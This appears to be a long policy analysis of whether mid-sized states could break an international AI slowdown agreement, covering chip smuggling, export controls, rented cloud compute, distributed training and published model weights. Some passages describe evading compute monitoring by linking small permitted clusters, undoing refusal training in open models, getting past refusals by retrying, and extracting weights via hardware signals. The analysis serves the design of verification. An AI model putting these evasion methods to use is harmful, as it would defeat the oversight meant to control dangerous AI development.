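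Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the alleged diversions. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors explicitly stated only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but other passages of the indictment suggest they believe at least half of all the chips did.

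The other case rests on journalism and concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

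Other prosecutions involve much smaller amounts. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against Hao Global, a Texas company, over exports and attempted exports worth at least $160 million. The plea deal indicates that 1,776 of the company's H100s reached China. Two cases in Singapore concern chips worth $250 million and $140 million.

Trade statistics suggest that a lot of smuggling goes unprosecuted. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China. C4ADS traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth just $13.4 million in total. Small dealers are hard to stop, but they would take a long time to equip a frontier project.

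### If China helped to enforce the controls

Under a slowdown agreement, China would enforce rules that its companies now pay to get around. Smugglers would lose nearly all their customers, and Chinese police could ask dealers where their chips came from. Large schemes would suffer most, because a company that orders tens of thousands of chips leaves invoices that investigators on both sides could compare.

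The smuggling networks could still look for new buyers. A holdout that obtained a twentieth of the estimated flow of smuggled chips into China in 2024 and 2025 would have 33,000 H100-equivalents. Mid-sized states have had little reason to smuggle chips so far, because most of them can buy chips openly. We therefore can't infer from the lack of known smuggling to France or India how many chips they could smuggle under an embargo.

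China could also become a source of smuggled chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips may already be there without accurate paperwork, and their owners might rather sell them abroad than surrender them to inspectors. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same computing speed, so if a tenth of those chips were smuggled out, a holdout could gain about 60,000 H100-equivalents. To prevent this, China would have to find and guard the chips already there, because a promise to stop imports would not cover them.

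### What American export rules allow

The current US export rules aim mainly to keep advanced chips away from China. Washington introduced them in October 2022 and in 2023 extended the licensing requirements to other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as Lennart Heim recounts in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Close allies could buy almost freely, China and other adversaries could not buy at all, and countries in the middle tier had a quota. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice as many if it aligned its own export controls with America's. American cloud companies that passed a government review could install and run more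 chips there outside the quota.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before it would have taken effect. Critics had warned that the rule would harm countries such as Malaysia, India and the UAE, which had planned their AI industries around imported chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the limits might push those countries towards Chinese technology. That objection would be much weaker under a slowdown agreement, since China would also refuse to sell.

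After the withdrawal, Washington went back to deciding case by case on sales to countries that need a licence, such as the sales to G42 and Humain. Policy towards China changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, but it relented in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Beijing then held back most imports, and Washington tightened its limits again in November 2026.

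Tavenner's October 2026 summary describes the controls as covering the most advanced chips for China and "other countries of concern". Such controls do little to limit South Korea, France or India. A coalition that wanted to cap these countries' stocks would need new controls, and could not count on the stocks staying small in the meantime.

### Buying early and making chips last

A government that expected an embargo could buy chips while talks were under way. An H100 cost $30,000 in 2025. If buildings, power and networking double that cost, $10 billion pays for about 167,000 chips, which a Gulf investment fund could afford. Getting the chips quickly would be harder, because demand for AI chips exceeds supply and the large American companies order far ahead.

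An approaching deadline would encourage states to buy more chips. When the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, a black market worth over $1 billion developed within about three months, according to the Financial Times. A coalition could avoid a similar rush by freezing exports on the day negotiations began, though this would punish states that might have joined.

A stockpile lasts until its chips fail or become obsolete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* assumes that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that many chips from 2023 or earlier are therefore still in use, but notes that the exact lifetime is disputed. In 2024, Meta published some of the best failure data, from 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run 220 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would be lost each year, and 62 percent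 would survive five years. The real loss was probably lower, since some faults need only a restart or a repair. Chips in storage wear out more slowly, so a state could also keep spares.

Obsolescence would hurt a holdout less than it hurts a company. Companies replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space. A state under embargo can't buy newer ones, and if its aim is strategic, it can tolerate a large power bill. As noted earlier, embargoed Gulf states would weaken as their chips aged, but the decline could take much longer than a normal replacement cycle.

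Better training methods could also outweigh the losses. If a state loses 9 percent of its chips each year while methods become three times as efficient, after a year its remaining chips can do 2.7 times as much effective training as the original stock could. Wear alone would reduce the state's training capacity only if algorithmic progress almost stopped.

### What these holdings could train

The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier training times: chips run at 40 percent of top speed, and methods do not improve. Most rows are existing systems, licences or plans. The row for smuggled chips uses the illustration above. The last row would require every country outside the United States and China to pool its chips, including those that American companies run.

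| Holding | H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI cap) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (trend for late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's ABCI 3.0 | 6,000 | 5 days | 7 years | 67 years |
| Germany's JUPITER | 24,000 | 1 day | 20 months | 17 years |
| A twentieth of the smuggling into China | 33,000 | 21 hours | 15 months | 12 years |
| Quota under the withdrawn diffusion rule | 50,000 | 14 hours | 10 months | 8 years |
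| UAE's licence for G42 | 88,000 | 8 hours | 5 months | 5 years |
| 1 percent of the world's stock, end of 2025 | 200,000 | 4 hours | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| South Korea's full plan | 650,000 | 1 hour | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| All chips outside the US and China, end of 2025 | 3.6 million | 12 minutes | 4 days | 6 weeks |

Any of these holdings would be enough to break the MIRI cap within a week. Matching the largest recent runs is much harder, and a developer also needs chips for experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that over the year it used roughly half its computing to serve customers and the other half for research and training. The chips allowed under G42's licence would cover about a tenth of that second half. The South Korean government's own 50,000 chips would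 cover about a seventh, and to get much closer the government would have to take over the chips meant for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver.

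## Could a holdout train on rented or scattered computers?

A government with too few chips could rent more from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power over the internet. It could also combine chips at many sites into one training run. Renting works only as long as the provider cooperates. Training across many sites is less efficient because data moves slowly between them.

### What a cloud provider can see

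A cloud provider knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and roughly how much power and network traffic the work requires. It normally does not look at the customer's code or data, and recent Nvidia chips can keep both encrypted while the work runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that power use alone would probably not reveal the type of work if a government were trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record what each kind of work looks like.

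For a large run, the size of the order reveals more. The table shows what a customer would need to finish in 100 days with H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed. The rental costs assume $2.50 an hour per chip, so they indicate scale rather than current prices.

| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI cap) | 290 | $1.8 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 146,000 | $880 million |
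| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (trend for late 2026) | 1.5 million | $8.8 billion |

An order just big enough to break the MIRI cap would look like ordinary business. But a frontier run would need one of the largest contracts in the industry, and any provider filling it would notice.

### Renting under American law

Chinese companies have rented chips abroad that they could not import. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta through an Indonesian telecoms firm. A training run on those chips could reach the MIRI cap in about five days.

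For years, American export law did not restrict renting out computing power over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces that law, decided in 2009 that providing such access is not an export and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

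BIS changed course on 19 November 2026. Under its new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in, or owned from, countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The firm considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years", but the statement, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), gives no examples.

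The rule measures computing power by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, counted across all data centres that operate as one. A customer just below the threshold could reach the MIRI cap in 38 days but would need more than fifty years to match Grok 4. The threshold would therefore keep a customer far from the frontier, but it is too loose to enforce the MIRI draft. It also does not apply to French, Indian or South Korean customers, because the rule targets America's adversaries.

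The rule controls where chips go but doesn't require a licence to rent them. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote use directly and impose penalties. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A similar bill passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Latham & Watkins (2026) reported that the new bill was waiting for the Senate Banking Committee to act. In early December a senator was still urging colleagues to pass export-control measures attached to the annual defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

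Rules on identifying customers have made less progress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for reports on foreign use of American clouds, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have made providers verify their foreign customers' identities. President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the department had finalized the rules. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The need for such a bill suggests that providers had no general duty to report.

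### Who controls the rented chips?

A slowdown coalition would start from a strong position because it would include China's large cloud companies and the American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power. These providers could end a forbidden training run by closing the customer's account, without inspectors or force. The customer would keep any model files it had already copied out, but would have no chips to continue training on. The coalition would still need to know who was renting its computers, so it would have to settle the customer identification rules that Washington left unfinished.

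Renting is more useful to a holdout if the provider is also outside the agreement. G42 in the UAE, for example, has a licence for chips equivalent to 88,000 H100s. If the UAE stayed out, G42 could rent these chips to another holdout with better researchers, or to scientists from member states whose governments had forbidden their work. A state with chips but few experts could therefore contribute to breakout or erosion without a research programme of its own.

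But renting adds no chips to the world's supply. A provider in a holdout state would face the same embargo as its government, and the government could not use the chips the provider rented out.

### Why training normally needs fast links

To train a model on many chips, developers usually give each group of chips a different part of the data. At every step, each group calculates an adjustment to every weight, and the groups must average their adjustments before the next step. For a model with 72 billion weights stored at 16 bits, one set of adjustments takes up 144 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link, common in modern data centres, carries that in about three seconds. A 100-megabit-per-second internet connection needs more than three hours, so the transfers alone would take 36 years over a run of 100,000 steps.

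Developers also split long texts across chips during training. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) tested a standard method of doing this on eight chips. The method ran more than 20 times slower over 300-megabit links than over 100-gigabit ones. Compressing the data removed nearly all of that gap, although the model had only 800 million parameters.

DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication training"), a Google DeepMind method, reduces how often the sites need to exchange data. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for perhaps a hundred steps. The sites then average their changes and start again from the result. This cuts traffic about a hundredfold, and later versions send the changes in pieces while training continues.

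But the copies drift apart while they train separately, so synchronising them less often produces a worse model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100-megabit links. When the copies synchronised every 100 steps, the chips spent 36 percent of their time computing. Synchronising every 500 steps raised that to 74 percent, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.7 to 22.7.

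### The largest scattered runs so far

INTELLECT-1, completed in late 2024, had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens at sites around the world. Its training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Meta had used some 600 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1-405B a few months earlier.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who needed no permission to join. Training on about 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the MIRI cap and a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. The chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, partly because the participants compressed the data they exchanged 146-fold, with almost no loss of quality. On three tests the model scored slightly below LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. The paper attributes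 the difference mainly to data and training recipes.

The record for scattered training thus grew about eightfold in 16 months, roughly as much as frontier runs would have grown at fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign here that scattered training is gaining on the frontier.

Large companies can do better because their sites are bigger and better connected. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023 over its own very fast network. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents a version of DiLoCo that keeps training when some chips fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google used this version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched the quality of training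 in one data centre.

### Could many permitted clusters add up to a forbidden run?

The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored because a single one would take years to reach the training cap. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who also works at MIRI, calculates what a well-funded developer could do with many such clusters in up to two years. The calculation assumes 100-megabit connections and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on an H100 as 16-bit arithmetic. The last column shows how much computing a well-designed run in a single data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

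| Nominal size of run | Clusters | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Two permitted clusters are therefore enough to break the cap, which is a serious flaw in the draft. Reaching the frontier is much harder. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the cost rises more than a hundredfold, while the equivalent computing only triples. Averaging works less well with more copies. Each cluster also has limited memory, so the developer has to train a model that is too small on far more data than it can use well.

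The largest configuration has about 75,000 H100s and achieves the equivalent of GPT-4's training run. In one data centre, the same chips could do that much computing in about eight days, even with 16-bit arithmetic. Grok 4's training used 24 times as much. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, developers could make up that difference in about three years. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it would take 17 months.

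These results come from a simulator, and nobody has combined thousands of small clusters in a real training run. Rahman extrapolates from smaller experiments, usually with pessimistic assumptions, and new methods could do better. The estimates also leave out post-training, which is easier to spread across sites.

The scenario fits a company hiding inside a member state better than a holdout government, which need not observe a 16-chip limit on its own territory. A holdout would gain more from linking a few larger sites, perhaps in several countries that do not want to send their chips or data abroad. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about 5,000 chips could be combined for a large training run. Ten of them, working at half the efficiency of a single data centre, could match Grok 4's training compute in about 19 months. Such a network would also be harder to stop with one attack, because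 destroying a site would erase only that site's latest work.

### Smaller clusters, memory limits and traffic checks

The coalition could lower the limit on unregistered clusters. A developer would then need more clusters, each holding a smaller part of the model. But a standard Nvidia server contains eight H100s, so a limit of four would put every such server on the register. Four H100s cost about $125,000 in 2025, which many hospitals and small companies could afford. Barnett warns that smaller limits make tracking harder and more intrusive.

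Rahman would rather add a limit on memory, since chips with the same total computing power can differ several-fold in memory. In the simulation, this raises the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half, to roughly $46 million. That would deter a small company but would hardly deter a government. A tight memory limit would also affect people who only run models. The best published models take up about a terabyte, and sixteen H100s together have 1.3 terabytes, so a limit much below 1.3 terabytes would require registration to run the largest ones.

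Internet providers could look for data transfers typical of scattered training, though Barnett doubts this would catch a competent adversary. The runs in the simulation use no more bandwidth than a good home connection provides, so volume alone would not reveal them. Governments would have to examine a lot of private traffic for an uncertain result, and providers in a holdout state could refuse to help.

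At registered sites, inspectors could restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. If such a group wrote 100,000 tokens a second for its users, the text would need only about 3 megabits a second, far less than the 100 megabits a second in the simulated training runs. Most customers would notice little, but the limit would slow work that moves images or video. The proposal dates from November 2024, before Covenant's 146-fold compression. As compression improves, training can run over slower links, so the limit would have to move closer to the bandwidth that ordinary inference needs.

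## What could a holdout do with published model weights?

A holdout does not have to train a model from scratch if someone else has published a good one. Once it has downloaded the weights, it can run the model without permission, train it further, and use it to write code and carry out experiments. The original developer cannot watch this work or cut off access.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Barnett puts a frontier training run at 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and notes that only a few are needed to run the finished model. Even Kimi K3, an unusually large model with 2.8 trillion parameters, fits on two servers. The user report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes K3 running on 16 H200 chips. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the MIRI draft would let a member run K3 on an unregistered cluster. Sixteen H100s would not be enough, because K3 needs nearly 1.7 terabytes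 of memory and they have only 1.3. A memory limit like the one Rahman proposes could therefore bring K3 under supervision, but not the smaller open models.

A state could also run many copies at once. Each copy of K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, according to the deployment guide from vLLM, a program for running models. If the 35,000 chips in G42's American licence were GB300s, they could run more than 4,000 copies. One of the guide's settings lets each copy handle 32 requests at a time, which would give the UAE about 140,000 AI workers.

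### How far behind are open models?

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026 and those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly sold closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. On 3 December K3.1 Pro still led the open models, but its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

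Most other measurements show a larger gap. Epoch AI uses its own combined index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro across several fields, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private ones.

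| Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index (Raschka) | K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months in December 2026 |
| Combined index (Epoch AI) | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | Best open models | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Best open models | 4 to 6 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
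| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Several fields (Digital Watch) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Best open models | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that open developers train partly for well-known tests. Results also vary by skill. K3 looked close to the frontier on general indexes, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it far behind at hacking. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

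These lags understate the distance to the true frontier, since companies have stronger unreleased models. None of the tests isolates skill at AI research, which would matter most to a holdout.

### Could further training take an open model past the frontier?

A holdout that only ran a downloaded model would stay behind a frozen frontier. To get past it, the holdout would have to improve the model, and the cheapest way to try is post-training.

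K3.1 Pro shows how much post-training can add. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3.1 Pro 81 percent. On another of the company's tests, the share of false claims fell from 23.4 to 8.3 percent.

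By Raschka's dates, no closed model on public sale matched K3.1 Pro's score until Claude Fable 5.1, around 1 September 2026. So if American companies had stopped releasing better models on 27 July, the day K3's weights came out, post-training would have taken K3 past the best of them in a roughly estimated three months.

A mid-sized state would probably need longer. Moonshot had built K3 itself and had unpublished data and training tools. It could also learn from the closed models that came out during those three months, and a real freeze would stop those releases. The comparison also leaves out unreleased American models. Still, it shows that an agreement limiting only new training runs could fail quickly if a capable developer remained outside it.

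Moonshot doesn't say how much compute K3.1 Pro took. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, gives some idea of the scale. Epoch AI estimates that R1's May 2025 version took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and Scher and colleagues put V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. The difference suggests that post-training took up to 10²⁴ FLOP, or a third as much as training the base model. Both estimates are rough, and newer models probably get much more post-training than R1 did.

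The MIRI draft limits further training to 10²³ FLOP, which even an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach in six months. A holdout with 1,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP of post-training, ten times the limit, in about a month, and one with 10,000 could do ten times more in the same period. These runs would take longer in practice, because chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently.

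Downloading a model gives a holdout the results of the research behind it and saves it the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a ninetieth of the compute used for Grok 4, which scored about the same on Epoch's index. A state with 10,000 H100s could repeat a run of that size in 17 days if it knew exactly how. But without the weights, it would first need the data and would have to repeat much of the trial and error behind the training method.

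Post-training has its own bottlenecks. Reinforcement learning needs large numbers of tasks with answers that a computer can check. Moonshot, for example, trained K3.1 Pro on tasks from hundreds of fields. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead, perhaps by training directly on feedback from their users. A government with a small programme and few users would have little such feedback.

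### Could an open model do the research itself?

A holdout could also use a downloaded model in place of the researchers it lacks. Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, which shows how much of the programming a model can take over. But research also requires someone to choose which experiments to run and work out what the results mean.

Open models have begun to do some of this too. In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking and trained a program to control the simulated body. It studied the results and looked for the causes of failures. When its first approach to the arm movements did not work, it tested how the simulator behaved. The simulated body collapsed within seconds at first, but by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds. AI researchers follow the same loop of experiment and correction, but Moonshot chose the example,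 and a walking simulation is much cheaper to run than an experiment on a large language model.

The computing power available for experiments limits what automated researchers can achieve. Suppose a well-equipped laboratory spends a year on a project, half of it thinking and coding and half waiting for experiments. AI that does the thinking and coding ten times as fast would cut the project to between six and seven months. With a tenth of the chips, the same experiments would take ten times as long, so the project would take five and a half years without AI, and the same AI would save only about five months of that.

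A chip shortage would matter less if the AI found ways to learn more from small experiments. Barnett thinks a sufficiently capable model could drive rapid progress in algorithms just by running. If so, the chips a holdout already has might be enough. METR's July test of AI agents suggests models had not reached that level by mid-2026, though several stronger ones have come out since.

### Does it matter when the freeze begins?

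If the freeze begins before anyone has built a model that can automate AI research, a holdout can download a model that programs well but still needs its own researchers and enough chips for post-training and experiments. The coalition can slow it by withholding chips, watching large data centres and offering the holdout's best scientists jobs elsewhere.

Publishing such a model would greatly weaken these measures. Every state with a few servers could then run expert AI researchers, so the coalition would have to control inference as well as training. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 1.25 million groups of 16 H100s. Inspectors who found 99.9 percent of that computing power would still miss the equivalent of 1,250 groups. Smaller models would make the search even harder. An August 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that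 models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match frontier performance within a year.

In Gan's model, the weak follower that needed 34 years for its advance past the frontier would need about three and a half if it had AI that surpasses human scientists, even if its stock of chips never grew. These figures are a model's outputs, but they show why an agreement would have to stop the release of such a system, whatever else it allowed.

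A freeze could also begin after a company has built an automated researcher but before anyone has published one. The company would then have to protect its model from theft, and the coalition would have to stop open developers from reaching the same level. Judging by how far open models have lagged recently, the coalition would have two to ten months to do so. A treaty that took two years to negotiate would come too late unless the main publishers had agreed to hold back in the meantime.

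### Why can't governments recall a model?

By the time a government objects to a release, other people already have the weights. Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published it. The weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, so they fit on a portable drive, and a 100-megabit internet connection can transfer them in a day and a half. K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but this is unlikely to stop a government that is prepared to defy the United States and China.

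Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model, but AISI points out that publication permanently removes these options. People with access to the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got round the refusals by trying again a few times.

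If a developer has built a dangerous model but not published it, other states might demand its deletion. Barnett explains that they could not verify the deletion, because ordinary training spreads many copies of a model across different chips and saves earlier versions. Even with a tamper-proof log of the training, someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. The developer would be the most likely to do this, since it has the best access to its own machines.

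A holdout would gain more from stealing a closed model than from downloading an open one, because the stolen model could be the frontier model itself. A pause would also make the theft more valuable. A stolen model now falls behind within months, but under a three-year pause it would stay at the frontier until the pause ended. Companies would have to guard the same weights against foreign intelligence services throughout.

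Governments have a slightly better chance of containing model weights after a theft than after publication. If only a few people hold the weights, governments might be able to stop further spread. But they could not be sure they had succeeded, and a state that stole a model for its own programme would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

### Who could stop publishing?

Most published weights come from China. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open releases from January 2025 to August 2026, nine of them Chinese. If China joined the coalition and enforced a ban on publishing stronger models, the supply would shrink at once. The United States would have to enforce the same ban, since American companies also publish weights, as Amazon did with Ergo on 1 December.

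Beijing has sent mixed signals about publishing model weights. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at an AI conference in Shanghai, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Yet *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that China is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models. Such controls could become part of a slowdown agreement, but they would not affect K3.1 Pro or other models already published, and a company that expected a ban might publish its best model early.

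Some holdouts could produce their own models. France has Mistral, which has two models in Lambert's timeline for 2023 but none after that. South Korea's government is paying for national models, including one with 688 billion parameters that the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) describes a smaller Korean model that the company considers competitive with leading open ones.

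Motif 3 also shows how much a developer can do with limited compute. Its training took an estimated 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the MIRI cap, based on the common rule of multiplying six by the parameters used per token (13.2 billion) and the number of training tokens (12.5 trillion). A Korean or French model would matter to the coalition mainly if it was better than the last Chinese release. Publishing its weights would then help every other holdout advance too, and the developer's government would have caused erosion without attempting a breakout.

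### What would states lose without open models?

Governments have good reasons to want open models. They can run one on their own computers without sending data abroad, adapt it to local needs, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Mozilla reports that a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and that farmers in East Africa use a small model to diagnose cassava diseases without a phone signal.

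American policy has strengthened the case for owning the weights. In 2026 the United States put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and a former Commerce Department official predicted that this would push other countries towards Chinese open models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Sharma argues that a country using a free model is still dependent, because the country needs the supplier's next release to keep up. A freeze would weaken that dependence, since no better model would be coming, and would make the last open release more valuable to every state that had kept a copy.

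The MIRI draft lets members keep running existing models, which would preserve most of these benefits. The harder dispute is over new models. More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter in July 2026 against broad American restrictions on open models. They argued that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic replied that wide access is at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, for instance, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

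Anthropic proposes compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, instead of a ban on open models, and accepts that the tests would work only if China took part. A slowdown agreement could require the same tests and allow the publication of models that pass. But testing a model at release would not be enough, because others can train it further. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the exploit tasks instead of 81 percent, so the removal made only a modest difference, and a holdout with suitable data could try to reverse it. Testers would have to estimate what a determined state could make of a model after months of post-training, and K3's rise from 33 percent on the same tasks shows how much a test at release could understate this.

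## Would mid-sized states want to break a slowdown?

Chips, rented servers and published models threaten an agreement only if a government decides to use them to break it. A government could refuse to sign and still build nothing forbidden. It could continue an ordinary national AI programme that happens to exceed the limits. Or it could try to build superintelligence while the great powers held back.

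Most of the plans that mid-sized states announced in 2025 and 2026 are industrial policy, meant to keep those states close to the frontier or make them less dependent on foreign suppliers. Many of the plans would still break a cap as low as MIRI's, so the coalition would face some violators that have no wish to endanger anyone.

### Reasons to stay out

A freeze would lock in today's ranking, with the United States and China at the top. After the Trump-Xi summit in September 2026, the economist García Herrero (2026) wrote in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither power intended to slow down and that everyone else was "not part of the conversation". If the two did agree on a slowdown without involving other governments, those governments might well see it as a permanent duopoly, and under MIRI's two-member council they would be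 partly right. BRICS leaders, whose group includes Russia, India and the UAE as well as China, declared in July 2025 that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance.

But the position of mid-sized states could get much worse without a freeze. The research organisation Forethought expects an American superintelligence to leave them far behind by default, and gives the example of an America that produces 99 percent of the world's output. A government that can't win the race therefore has some reason to prefer a freeze, which would stop the gap from growing.

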